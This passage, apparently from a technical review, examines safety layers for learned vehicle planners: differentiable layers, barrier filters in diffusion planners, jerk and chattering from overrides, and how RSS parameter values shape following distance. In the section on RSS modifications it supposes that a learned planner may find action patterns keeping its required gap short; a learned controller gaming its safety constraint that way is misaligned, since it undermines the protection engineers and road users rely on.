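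In simulation, the method kept the robot upright more often than ordinary reinforcement learning and than a learned barrier function that looked only one step ahead. The tests included random errors in the actions, sudden pushes and rough ground that the robot had not trained on. Looking farther ahead didn't always help. With a one-second horizon, the critic was harder to train and too cautious under new conditions, and performance tended to drop. The method has no formal safety guarantee, because the safety function is itself a prediction. If a certain kind of fall was missing from the critic's training, the critic can rate the action that leads to it as safe. Similarly, a car's safety layer trained on examples of collisions may miss an unusual one.

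### Recent layers for driving

*A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies joint training to a car that steers with all four wheels. The network proposes ten successive pairs of front and rear steering angles. A quadratic program corrects the first pair, a vehicle model predicts the resulting motion, and this prediction sets the constraints for correcting the next pair. An early correction can therefore change what the layer permits later. The constraints cover the steering mechanism, the grip of each tyre, and the combination of rotation and sideslip, which is the angle between where the car points and where it travels.

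The network first spent 160 rounds imitating an expert controller without the layer, then 340 with it. The researchers tested four versions in simulated emergency lane changes at 80–90 km/h:

| Version | Largest distance from the path | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.46 m | 0.12 m |
| Network with a fixed filter | More than 3 m, manoeuvre failed | Not reported |
| Network with the differentiable layer, no joint training | 1.87 m | 0.50 m |
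| Network and layer after joint training | 0.34 m | 0.10 m |

Adding a safety layer to a finished network made the car much worse at following its path, which could cause a collision in an emergency lane change. Joint training more than reversed this decline, but it's less clear that backpropagation through the layer was the reason. In the standard configuration, the layer's own safety parameters stayed fixed, and the network learned from the corrected steering angles as fixed targets. The only part of the loss that passed through the quadratic programs had a weight of 10⁻⁷. Most of the benefit probably came from training the network to anticipate the corrections and from separate penalties for risky predicted motion.

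The jointly trained car also drove closer to the limits of its envelope. On paths it had not trained on, its mean distance from the path was 2.0 cm, compared with 3.6 cm for a controller of the expert's type, but its mean sideslip was about twice as large. In a sharp turn on a slippery road, it briefly exceeded the layer's stability limit. The layer permits this because its tyre and stability constraints include slack, which allows violations at a high penalty. The slack ensures that the program still has a solution when the constraints conflict. Xiong and colleagues say that the slack, the simplified vehicle model and the assumption that the car knows its own state rule out a strict guarantee.

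A safety layer can also run inside a diffusion planner, which starts from a random trajectory and removes the noise in repeated steps until a plausible plan emerges. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies a barrier filter at every step. The filter takes the planner's current estimate of the final trajectory, simulates a car following it, and reduces the speed wherever the barrier condition fails, without changing the steering. The next step starts from the corrected trajectory, so the planner can adapt the rest of the plan to it. The network's parameters never change, so the planner adapts within a single plan rather than through training.

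Ku and Lyu tested their filter on the 68 scenarios in the standard nuPlan benchmark where the original planner collided. The full method cut the collision rate in this set from 100% to 10.3%. Filtering only the finished plan cut it to 16.9%, so most of the gain came from the filter itself and a smaller part from letting the planner respond. The full method took five times as long as the original planner and produced two plans per second, while filtering only the finished plan took 1.5 times as long. Overall driving scores on two broader test sets also improved, from 0.83 to 0.88 and from 0.69 to 0.78.

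An older approach, SafeDiffuser, also applies barrier conditions during denoising, but its three variants still collided in 79–89% of the same scenarios. It guarantees that the plan stays in the safe set from one denoising step to the next, but not that the car stays safe when driving the finished trajectory, which its tyres and steering may be unable to follow. Ku and Lyu therefore apply the barrier condition along the simulated drive.

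Ku and Lyu's own guarantee has a similar gap. They prove that the filter can always find a permitted speed, because at zero speed the distance to another vehicle stops shrinking. But the calculation includes only the motion of the planner's own car, and another vehicle can still hit that car when it is stopped. The proof also does not account for the limit on how hard the car can brake. They attribute the remaining collisions to simulated traffic that sometimes closes in on the car from all sides.

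## Why overrides feel abrupt and how planners learn to avoid them

Passengers feel an override mainly as jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Steady braking at 2 m/s² is mild, but going from zero to 2 m/s² in a tenth of a second is a jerk of 20 m/s³, which feels like a jolt. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* uses 1.5 m/s³ as the threshold for comfortable jerk.

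An override layer that acts at the last permissible moment cannot brake gently. If it intervenes only when immediate braking at 4 m/s² is just enough, it has to apply all of that braking at once. Building up to it gradually, at 1.5 m/s³, would take 2.7 seconds, during which a car initially travelling at 30 m/s would cover about 75 m.

Switching between two controllers with different plans also causes jerk. If the planner is accelerating into a gap and the fallback controller is built to stop in the lane, the command jumps when the fallback takes over and again when it hands back control.

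Repeated switching near the limit is called chattering. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) explain that it happens when the planner steers the system towards the limit, the filter stops it, and the planner steers towards the limit again as soon as the filter accepts its proposals. They warn that chattering can also make the system less safe, because engineers may not have tested the filter's model of the vehicle with such rapid command changes.

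### A car that keeps returning to the limit

The numbers in this example are invented. A car follows another that drives at a constant 20 m/s, and its planner always proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². Every half second, a replacement layer checks whether the car would take at least two seconds to cover the gap at its current speed. If not, the layer brakes at 4 m/s² until the next check.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Acceleration until the next check (m/s²) |
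|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 41.0 | 40 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 40.9 | 41 | −4 (override) |
| 1.0 | 18.5 | 41.1 | 37 | +1 |
| 3.0 | 20.5 | 42.1 | 41 | +1 |
| 3.5 | 21.0 | 41.8 | 42 | −4 (override) |
| 4.0 | 19.0 | 41.8 | 38 | +1 |
| 6.0 | 21.0 | 41.8 | 42 | −4 (override) |

From 3.5 seconds on, the car repeats a 2.5-second cycle, braking for half a second and accelerating for two seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, each switch from +1 to −4 m/s² produces a jerk of 25 m/s³, about 17 times the comfortable value.

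Accelerating until the layer intervenes gains the car nothing, because its average speed is still 20 m/s. A planner that held 20 m/s once the gap was long enough would travel just as fast and never trigger the layer, but it would learn to do this only if training penalized jerk or overrides. Alternatively, the layer's designer could leave the planner unchanged and use a projection layer that reduced the proposed acceleration just enough to keep the two-second gap. The car would then reach 20 m/s smoothly, even if the planner kept proposing to accelerate.

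### Anticipating overrides at intersections

Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, trained planners to merge and cross at simulated intersections where obstacles hide some of the traffic. Their safety layer makes worst-case assumptions:

- a hidden car is approaching at maximum speed from the nearest point that is out of view;
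- visible cars on crossing lanes are accelerating, and the measurements of their distance and speed are off by three standard deviations;
- the car ahead, measured with the same error, brakes to a standstill.

A state is safe if the planner's car could stop at least 0.5 m before the conflict zone, or leave the intersection with at least 0.5 seconds to spare. The layer approves an action if the car would still be in a safe state at the next decision, 0.3 seconds later, even in the worst case.

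The planner chooses a jerk of −1.5, 0 or +1.5 m/s³, so its own driving never exceeds the comfortable value. If the layer rejects the choice, it substitutes an emergency manoeuvre with a jerk of up to 5 m/s³. The planner earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 point if the layer intervenes, which also ends the training episode. There is no separate reward for speed, so only discounting favours reaching the goal sooner.

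Kamran and colleagues found that under such strict assumptions, ordinary reinforcement learning produces planners that either drive extremely cautiously or drive fast and trigger too many interventions. They therefore used distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of returns an action might bring instead of just the average. The planner ranks actions by the average of their worst outcomes. A setting, α, determines what share of the outcomes is included in that average, and engineers can change it after training.

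Suppose that accelerating returns 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the tenth, while waiting always returns 0.6. Accelerating has the higher average return, 0.71, but the worst fifth of its outcomes average −0.05, so a planner with α = 0.2 waits. The planner accelerates only if α is above about 0.63.

The researchers compared this planner with a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which learns only average returns, and with a rule-based planner that always takes the fastest approved action. They measured interference by squaring each emergency jerk, adding up the squares and dividing by the number of episodes. The table shows the ranges across three combinations of sensor noise and cooperation by other drivers:

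| Planner | Average crossing time (s) | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 7.7–7.8 | 83.6–103.1 |
| Distributional, fastest setting | 8.8–9.9 | 25.0–43.1 |
| Distributional, most comfortable setting | 11.1–12.2 | 10.0–25.5 |
| DQN | 20.0–21.4 | 10.8–20.1 |

No planner collided, because the safety layer could override all of them. One decision at the maximum emergency jerk of 5 m/s³ adds 25 to the interference total, so the rule-based planner's interference is equivalent to about one second of maximum jerk per intersection.

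Kamran and colleagues report that the distributional planner needed 83% less interference than the rule-based one while taking slightly longer to cross, but their detailed results show a larger delay. The most comfortable setting reduced interference by 72–88% but took 43–57% longer, and the fastest reduced it by 53–70% but took 14–28% longer. The researchers tried ten values of α and reported the best for each measure, which makes the planner look a little better than it would with a value fixed in advance. Because the interference measure squares the jerk, the reduction could come from fewer interventions, gentler ones or both.

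The planner can't change how hard the layer brakes. When Kamran and colleagues raised the limit on emergency jerk, the layer could wait longer before acting, so the rule-based planner crossed faster, but the average jerk increased. With a low limit, the layer has to step in earlier, so the car is slower and the ride is more comfortable.

### Correcting a proposal before it becomes an emergency

When every intervention is penalized, the right size for the penalty can be hard to find. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) shows this outside driving, with a simulated robot trained to reach the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the shield acted. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot prioritized avoiding the shield above all else and did poorly at its task.

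They propose a second check that acts before the shield needs to. Each of the planner's actions lasts several control steps. At every control step, the shield checks that the robot could take one more step and then stop safely. The new check runs before the action starts and asks whether the robot could complete the whole action and then stop safely. If not, it changes the action in one of two ways:

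- **Proactive replacement** tries random actions until one passes, and otherwise uses a neutral action, such as not moving.
- **Proactive projection** keeps the direction of the planned movement but shortens it, so that the robot stops short of any area an obstacle might reach.

The shield stays in place in case the new check can't find a safe action.

In the button task and a similar one with a target area, projection greatly reduced the number of emergency interventions and slightly lowered the return. Replacement helped less, because random sampling often found no safe action. The researchers also trained a robot arm with six joints to reach targets near a moving person. The shield intervened on 2.5% of steps when used alone and on about 0.25% when combined with either method. Projection slightly reduced the arm's performance, while replacement did not. An adaptive penalty similar to the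 one in EGPO failed to produce a good policy for the arm, even after extensive tuning.

The tenfold reduction shows that early, mild corrections can replace late, harsh ones. However, it doesn't show that the planner learned to make safer proposals, because Thumm and colleagues count only emergency interventions, and a proactive correction is also an override. Milder corrections would also benefit passengers in a car, but the planner could still depend on them.

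### Braking with limited jerk

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, build gentler braking into the safety envelope itself. Their version of RSS is for driver assistance, and it allows any braking profile, meaning any rule for how a car's speed falls over time. In the profile they recommend, braking builds up at a constant jerk j until it reaches b_min, and then stays there until the car stops. If the car isn't accelerating at the start, the build-up takes T = b_min/j, and the smallest safe gap is

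d = v_r T − j T³/6 + (v_r − j T²/2)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers while the braking builds up, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. The formula applies if the car reaches full braking before it stops. With both cars at 30 m/s and the braking values from the earlier RSS example (4 and 8 m/s²), the required gaps are:

| Jerk limit (m/s³) | Time to full braking (s) | Required gap (m) |
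|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 62 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 95 |

In this example, comfortable braking requires 39 m more gap. The resulting gap is still shorter than the 103 m in the earlier example, but only because that figure includes a one-second response time during which the car accelerates. The new formula assumes that the brakes respond immediately.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast this with automatic emergency braking, which usually acts when the time to collision is between one and two seconds. If a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s, a system with a two-second threshold will not brake until the gap is 2 cm. Emergency braking is so abrupt that a false alarm is dangerous, so manufacturers tune these systems to avoid false alarms and accept missing some real threats. A false alarm with gentle braking does less harm, so engineers can make the system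 more sensitive and use it at higher speeds.

The case for this braking profile is theoretical and doesn't include measurements of comfort. The profile limits jerk only while braking builds up, and it assumes the driver's acceleration can drop to zero at once. The system stops braking as soon as the gap is safe again, so a planner that then accelerated straight back to the limit would still cause repeated braking, although each episode would be gentler.

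### Looking further ahead to reduce chattering

Predictive safety filters plan several steps ahead to check that a safe path exists, but most try to minimize only the immediate correction. They leave a proposal alone for as long as possible, even if this makes a large correction necessary a moment later. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the filter to minimize a weighted sum of the next M corrections:

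|c₀|² + 0.85 |c₁|² + 0.85² |c₂|² + …

Here c₀ is the correction at the current step, and c₁ is the correction expected at the next step. The filter estimates future corrections by simulating what the controller would do over the next M steps. When M = 1, this is the standard filter.

They tested it on a real Crazyflie drone whose controller kept trying to fly past a position limit. The controller was a conventional one, not a learned policy. These are averages over five flights:

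| Filter | Change in commands | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, M = 1 | 30.3 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Standard, with a penalty for changing commands | 15.9 | 0.44 | 299 |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 0.30 | 194 |

The drone's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter with M = 10 intervened 2.5 times as often as the standard one, but made smaller corrections. A car could therefore ride more smoothly even with a higher override rate. Penalizing changes in the command also reduced chattering, but in a simulated test it altered rapid movements that were safe.

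The longer horizon also helped learned policies. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, some of which used policies trained by reinforcement learning, it reduced the change in commands by up to 73%, but increased computing time by about 60% with M = 10.

In driving, this would be easier to apply to planners that output a trajectory. The filter needs to know what the planner will propose next, and a trajectory already supplies this for the next few seconds. If a planner instead turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration, the filter would have to predict future images as well.

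### Comfort measurements since 2025

The largest recent comparison of abrupt and gradual overrides, *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), used 83 human drivers in a racing simulator. One group had a last-resort filter, which did nothing until the car was about to leave the safe set and then handed full control to a fallback policy. Another had a gradual filter based on a control barrier function and projection, and a third had no filter.

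The gradual filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average change to the driver's input was about 40% smaller. It also produced significantly less jerk, drivers rated the ride as smoother, and its failure rate was no worse. The simulator didn't move the drivers, so their ratings reflect what they saw and how the car responded, not the forces passengers would feel.

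These results may not carry over fully to learned planners. Oh and colleagues point out that people can only turn a wheel or press a pedal so fast, so a filter that stays close to their input keeps some of its smoothness. A neural network has no limit on how fast its commands can change unless engineers add one.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a shield with automatic emergency braking in scenarios where a car would hit a pedestrian if neither acted. Average jerk was 1.00 m/s³ with emergency braking alone, 0.93 with both systems and 0.65 with the shield alone. Adding the shield halved the use of the emergency brake, and the car kept a similar distance from pedestrians in all three cases. Jerk varied a lot within each condition, with standard deviations between 0.65 and 0.86.

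The planner itself can be the main source of jerk. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained planners in a simulator based on recorded traffic. The training rewarded reaching the goal and penalized collisions and leaving the road, but had no comfort term. Without limits on jerk, the planners avoided collisions by braking and steering suddenly. On well over a quarter of steps, they exceeded limits based on the most aggressive human driving, and the worst jerk was about 46 times the limit.

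The researchers then restricted the planner at each step to accelerations and steering rates within those limits. One version cut excessive commands back to the limit, which caused action aliasing among the planner's 91 options. Another spread all 91 options across the permitted range:

| Version | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| No comfort limits | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Commands cut back to the limit | 96.8% | 1.68% |
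| Options spread across the permitted range | 96.9% | 1.65% |

Both restricted versions almost eliminated the violations. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the downside as small, but collisions more than tripled, so some of the violent manoeuvres had been preventing crashes. With the options spread across the range, the planner also spent about 74% of its driving time at accelerations between the normal and the aggressive limit, sacrificing comfort as expected when the reward has no comfort term.

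### What only the layer's designer can fix

A planner can learn to slow down before the gap gets too short, but it can't anticipate an override caused by a false detection in the layer or influence how harshly the layer reacts. Sharing information between the planner and the layer can help with both problems.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests such an exchange in simulation. In one direction, the safety layer uses lane information from the planner side. This helps it identify when a falsely detected obstacle is outside the car's lane, so it can often release the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. But an error in the lane information can now affect both the planner side and the safety layer, so designers have to restrict how the layer uses it.

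The layer sends its constraints to the planner early so that the planner can change its route before the layer has to brake. This helps only if the planner can act on them in time. In the nuPlan simulator, the planner sometimes changed lanes in time, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In a similar experiment in the CARLA simulator, the planner replanned too late or not at all, and every run ended early.

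A gentler fallback can also be slower to react in an emergency. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff trained a masked planner on recorded urban traffic. If no manoeuvre was safe, a fail-safe planner took over and the learned planner lost 10 points, which gave it a reason to avoid such situations. It never caused a collision. But they note that their fail-safe planner is tuned for comfort, which limits how quickly it can react when another driver breaks the rules. Better anticipation by the learned planner would not make that reaction faster. A fallback for such emergencies needs to be able to brake hard, even if the layer brakes gently whenever it has time.

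## How the safety model's assumptions become the driving style

A planner that drives at the limit of its safety envelope keeps the minimum gap the safety formula allows. In RSS, that gap depends on an assumed response time, an acceleration and two braking rates. Engineers chose these values for a worst-case proof, but they also determine how closely the car follows in everyday traffic.

### The same formula with different values

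The table shows variations on the earlier example, in which both cars travel at 30 m/s and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² until it responds. The last column shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the required gap.

| Response time (s) | Braking, rear car (m/s²) | Braking, front car (m/s²) | Required gap (m) | Headway (s) | Cars per hour |
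|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 122 | 4.1 | 850 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 103 | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 79 | 2.6 | 1,280 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 0.7 | 4,260 |

At this speed, the NGSIM drivers' typical gap of 1.3 seconds is 39 m, and Germany's recommended gap of 1.8 seconds is 54 m. A planner driving at the safety model's limit would leave far more room than either with any of the first three sets of values, but with the last set it would follow closely enough to be fined in Germany.

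Halving the response time saves 24 m. Assuming equal braking saves another 59 m, because the two stopping distances then nearly cancel. What remains is a headway of about ρ(1 + a/b), where b is the shared braking rate. Here that comes to 0.67 seconds, at almost any speed. With unequal rates, the formula adds

(v²/2) · (1/b_min − 1/b_max)

which grows with the square of the speed. For rates of 4 and 8 m/s², this is 14 m at 15 m/s and 56 m at 30 m/s. On a motorway, the assumed difference in braking can therefore matter more than how quickly the computer reacts.

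### Values from engineering judgement

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that calculates RSS distances, explains how the library's developers chose its starting values. They used two seconds as a common-sense response time for human drivers and one second for the automated car, because it should react faster. The braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools.

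Intel acknowledges that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and questions whether a safety model may assume less than is physically possible. But a large difference between the two braking rates makes the car drive too defensively to take part in dense traffic. The 8 m/s² figure is therefore a compromise. Assuming 12 m/s² instead would add 19 m, as the first row of the table shows.

The developers chose the sideways acceleration values to let cars pass each other, so the values are based more on lane width than on driver behaviour. In a 3 m lane, a 2 m wide car has half a metre on each side. RSS assumes that a neighbouring car may drift towards the lane line for its full two-second response time before it corrects. If the drift and correction were equally strong, both would have to stay below 0.1 m/s² to fit into half a metre, and a lane change would take almost eight seconds. Intel chose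 0.2 m/s² for the drift and 0.8 m/s² for the correction, which together take up exactly half a metre.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the assumed braking of the front car is very high, real braking will rarely exceed it, but the following car will drive extremely defensively. If the assumed braking is infinite, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 159 m.

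*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the values as reasonable and foreseeable assumptions about the worst that other drivers will do, which developers can adjust to local expectations. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 builds on the same idea. It lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must make about other road users, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead. It calls for developers to cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour but does not prescribe the numbers.

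### Calibration on recorded driving

Researchers have also fitted the values to recordings of human drivers. *AV Safety Metrics* (Elli, 2021) used three hours of drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles at two freeway locations in Los Angeles. It separated ordinary car following from safety-critical events, the 0.15% of cases in which a car braked at 4 m/s² or harder. An optimization program then searched for the values that brought the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps drivers kept in ordinary following, without making it shorter than the gaps in critical events.

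The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds. Elli then replaced it with 0.5 seconds, an assumed response time for an automated vehicle. With the other values from the 103 m example, that change alone would cut the required gap from 148 m to 79 m.

Replacing one fitted value is risky because different sets of values can produce the same gap. At 30 m/s, the formula gives 79 m for a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s². It also gives 79 m for a response time of 1.92 seconds if both cars brake at 6.9 m/s². Changing 1.92 to 0.5 in the second set reduces the gap to 20 m. The fitted "response time" may include general caution unrelated to reactions, and replacing the value removes that caution too. Recordings at many speeds help to separate the effects of response time and braking, since the braking term grows with the square of the speed.

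Human drivers vary around a typical following distance, but RSS, once calibrated to their driving, treats that distance as a minimum. A planner that drives at this minimum may look like an average driver in steady traffic, but the claim that its gap is safe depends on a proof whose assumptions nobody measured directly.

Safety models can also be calibrated for rare dangerous moments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance*, took 200 cut-ins with a time to collision below 3 seconds from a study of everyday driving in Shanghai, and replaced the human driver in simulation with an adaptive cruise controller. With RSS built in, the average time to collision was 2.86 seconds longer than with the human driver and 0.94 seconds longer than with the same controller without RSS. This is good evidence that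 the calibrated model helps in an emergency, but a sample of emergencies can't show how it affects ordinary driving.

One set of RSS parameter values may not fit every situation, even for one type of vehicle. *Evaluation of false alarm alarms in truck FCW*, a study of collision warnings in trucks, sorted 450 avoidance manoeuvres into three groups by driving characteristics and calibrated RSS for different driving scenarios.

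### Effects on traffic, and attempts to shorten the gap

*Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* (Ahn and Kim, 2022) reports that most simulation studies have found that RSS keeps cars safe but harms traffic flow, because it requires longer gaps than necessary. Several researchers have therefore tried to shorten these gaps.

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, replaced the assumed maximum acceleration with the car's own acceleration at the previous time step, or zero if it was braking. They also added a fixed standstill gap. With these changes, a car holding a steady speed in the 103 m example would need 86 m plus the standstill gap.

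Both versions ran on 6,146 car-following scenarios from Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. The modified version had higher average speeds, smaller gaps and more comfortable acceleration. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they had been with the human driver. With the modified formula and one of the two controllers, the average minimum time to collision in most near-crashes rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

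However, the changes caused some problems with acceleration stability, and Hassanin and colleagues had to modify the controllers as well. One likely reason is that the car's own behaviour now changes the limit. If a car following at the shorter distance starts to accelerate at 2 m/s², it needs another 16.5 m at the next step.

Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) also considered the car's intentions when setting the distance at which RSS steps in. In simulations where the car ahead braked suddenly, this version was about as safe as the original in most risky scenarios and followed more efficiently.

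Intel considered the idea for its library and rejected it. A car can speed up when no acceleration was planned, for example downhill, and if RSS became a legal rule, the required gap would have to hold regardless of the plan. If a learned planner's actions can change the required gap, training may also find a pattern of actions that keeps the gap short when a shorter gap is useful, which the formula's designers never considered.

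### SafeCast: values inferred from observed trajectories

Safety parameters can also enter a neural network's training directly. *SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents a motion forecasting model, which predicts where surrounding vehicles will go over the next few seconds but doesn't drive the car. The network receives RSS distances between the vehicles as inputs, along with positions and speeds, so it can learn that a driver who is too close to the car ahead will probably slow down.

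For motorways, Liao and colleagues set the response time to 0.8 seconds. They inferred the limits on acceleration and braking from the vehicles' past trajectories instead of fixing them, partly to make the safety distances less conservative. On the NGSIM data, the full model's typical error five seconds ahead was 2.89 m, compared with 3.02 m without the part of the network that compares safety distances between vehicles. The gain is modest, and the experiment doesn't show whether inferring the limits works better than fixing them. They acknowledge that their approach may miss much of the variation in real driving, and they plan to add road surface and weather.

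Inferred values make sense for forecasting, which predicts what drivers usually do. But an override layer must account for what the driver ahead might do in an emergency, and ordinary traffic rarely shows this. SafeCast bases its predictions on three seconds of observation of each vehicle, and hard braking was so rare in Elli's recordings that a history this short would almost never contain it.

Suppose an override layer assumes that the car ahead can't brake harder than 3 m/s² because it has never observed the car do so. With a response time of 0.8 seconds and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car, the RSS formula would require no gap. The original proof doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that when the rear car has better brakes, the formula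 can miss a collision that happens while the cars are still braking, because it compares only their stopping positions. Their corrected formula requires a gap of 9.6 m. A planner trained to follow as closely as the uncorrected formula allows could learn to drive bumper to bumper.

### When the values are too strict

With strict values, a planner that keeps the minimum gap still leaves room that other drivers will use. If a 5 m long car moves into the middle of the 103 m gap at the same speed, it leaves 49 m, or 1.6 seconds, behind it. Many human drivers would not react at all. But the gap is now less than half of what the formula requires, so the override layer brakes at 4 m/s². After about 1.5 seconds, the gap is long enough for the reduced speed, but the car has slowed from 108 to 86 km/h. The driver behind has to brake too, with no visible reason.

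In dense traffic, the next car may cut in before the gap has grown back. The planner can't prevent this by keeping a shorter gap, because that would break the limit. It can only slow down or change lanes.

Timid driving creates pressure to loosen the safety model's settings. The company that hears complaints from passengers and other drivers can usually change the settings itself, and in Intel's library this only requires editing configuration values. The changes by Hassanin, Chai and their colleagues also make the model less cautious. Shorter gaps can be justified, but anyone who judges a change only by speed and comfort will tend to favor less caution. A crash that the longer gap would have prevented may not appear in the data for years.

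### When the values are too loose

If the reward favours closeness, a planner will follow the car ahead as closely as the safety model's assumptions allow. Assuming that both cars brake at the same rate is a realistic example of an assumption that can allow too small a gap. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares its own method with an RSS safeguard that assumes a braking rate of 4 m/s² for both cars and a maximum acceleration of 1.4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and both cars travelling at 30 m/s, the standard formula would require a gap of about 20 m. If the front car actually braked at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 4 m/s², the rear car would need 77 m.

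Even small errors in the assumptions matter if the planner leaves no margin. The 20 m envelope in the last row of the first table assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars. Suppose a hypothetical planner A always follows at exactly this limit, while planner B aims for a gap of 45 m, with a standard deviation of 8 m. The table below shows how much gap the cars would need if one assumption were wrong, and how often each planner would be closer than that.

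| Error | Gap really needed (m) | Planner A too close | Planner B too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | Never | 0.1% of the time |
| Measured gap is 2 m too long | 22.3 (as measured) | Always | 0.2% |
| Response takes 0.7 s, not 0.5 s | 28.7 | Always | 2% |
| Rear car brakes at 5 m/s², not 6 | 36.4 | Always | 14% |
| Front car brakes at 8 m/s², not 6 | 39.1 | Always | 23% |

Being too close causes a crash only if the front car brakes as hard as the proof allows. Planner A crashes in every such emergency. With the slower response, for example, it hits the car in front at a relative speed of 5.6 m/s (20 km/h). Planner B avoids a crash in about 98% of the same emergencies, so the same error in response time makes planner A crash about 50 times as often as planner B.

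This advantage shrinks as the error grows. A mistake about braking puts the true limit so far from the assumed one that planner B is also often too close. A planner's own margin therefore protects well against small errors in measurement and timing, but it doesn't replace a sound estimate of braking.

A planner at the limit of a strict envelope can also be safe, because the envelope's pessimistic assumptions already include a margin. The 103 m gap is calculated for a rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s². If the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it needs just 47 m, even with a response time of 1.2 seconds. This margin is less visible than a deliberate one, and it disappears if someone replaces the pessimistic values with more realistic ones.

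### Roads and brakes that change

Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why a car's braking ability varies. Brakes overheat or get wet, tyres wear down, and a car in a tight bend has less grip left for braking. The car ahead may also have better tyres or brakes than the model assumes. They conclude that people are unlikely to want to use a car with a single worst-case setting, because an icy hill requires so much more distance than a flat, dry road.

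The hardest case is a road surface that changes during the manoeuvre. Suppose the front car brakes at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, while the rear car brakes on packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, which allows about 2.9 m/s². The rear car would then need a gap of 149 m instead of the 103 m in the earlier example. Snow under both cars would be less dangerous because it would limit the front car's braking too.

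Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own assumed values and its own proof. Each proof holds within its category, but the car may still pick the wrong category. A planner that drives at the safety model's limit also changes its driving style whenever the category changes.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice with a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and answers in text. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in the front camera image. A fixed rule converts these labels into a friction coefficient and a measure of how reliably the car can see ahead, and these two values set the limits of an RSS-based envelope. Low friction also makes braking and steering limit each other more, since both use the same grip. A conventional controller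 then chooses the best way to drive within the envelope, 20 times per second.

In the CARLA simulator, this system completed every trial in a range of weather, road and lighting conditions and did better than a conventional controller. Adapting to friction and to visibility each contributed. The car slowed before bends on snow and kept a longer headway in rain at night.

The guarantee now depends on the labels. The model can label a road surface dry, wet or snowy, but it has no label for ice. At 30 m/s, the car covers 60 m between labels. Yang and colleagues tested a controller that plans by optimization, not a learned planner. A planner trained inside such an envelope might learn to rely on the labels as well, and a wrong "dry" label would then affect both the safety limit and the planner's proposed action.

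### Who sets the values

A good reason to keep these assumptions explicit is that anyone who knows the four RSS values can repeat the calculations above and argue for a different number. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* presents the model partly as a way to start such a debate among carmakers, regulators and the public. A planner trained by imitation also has a following distance, but nobody chose it. It results from many network parameters combined, so engineers can measure it in tests but can't look it up.

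The argument works only if companies publish their values and describe how their planners use them. A published minimum gap of 20 m matters much less for a car that normally keeps 45 m than for one that always drives at the minimum. For a learned planner, it would therefore be useful to publish the distribution of its actual gaps as well as the limit.

Developers now mostly choose the values themselves, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose them. Their proposal allowed the values to differ for human drivers, automated cars and slippery roads. Elli also presented her calibration as a tool to help governments choose an acceptable level of risk.

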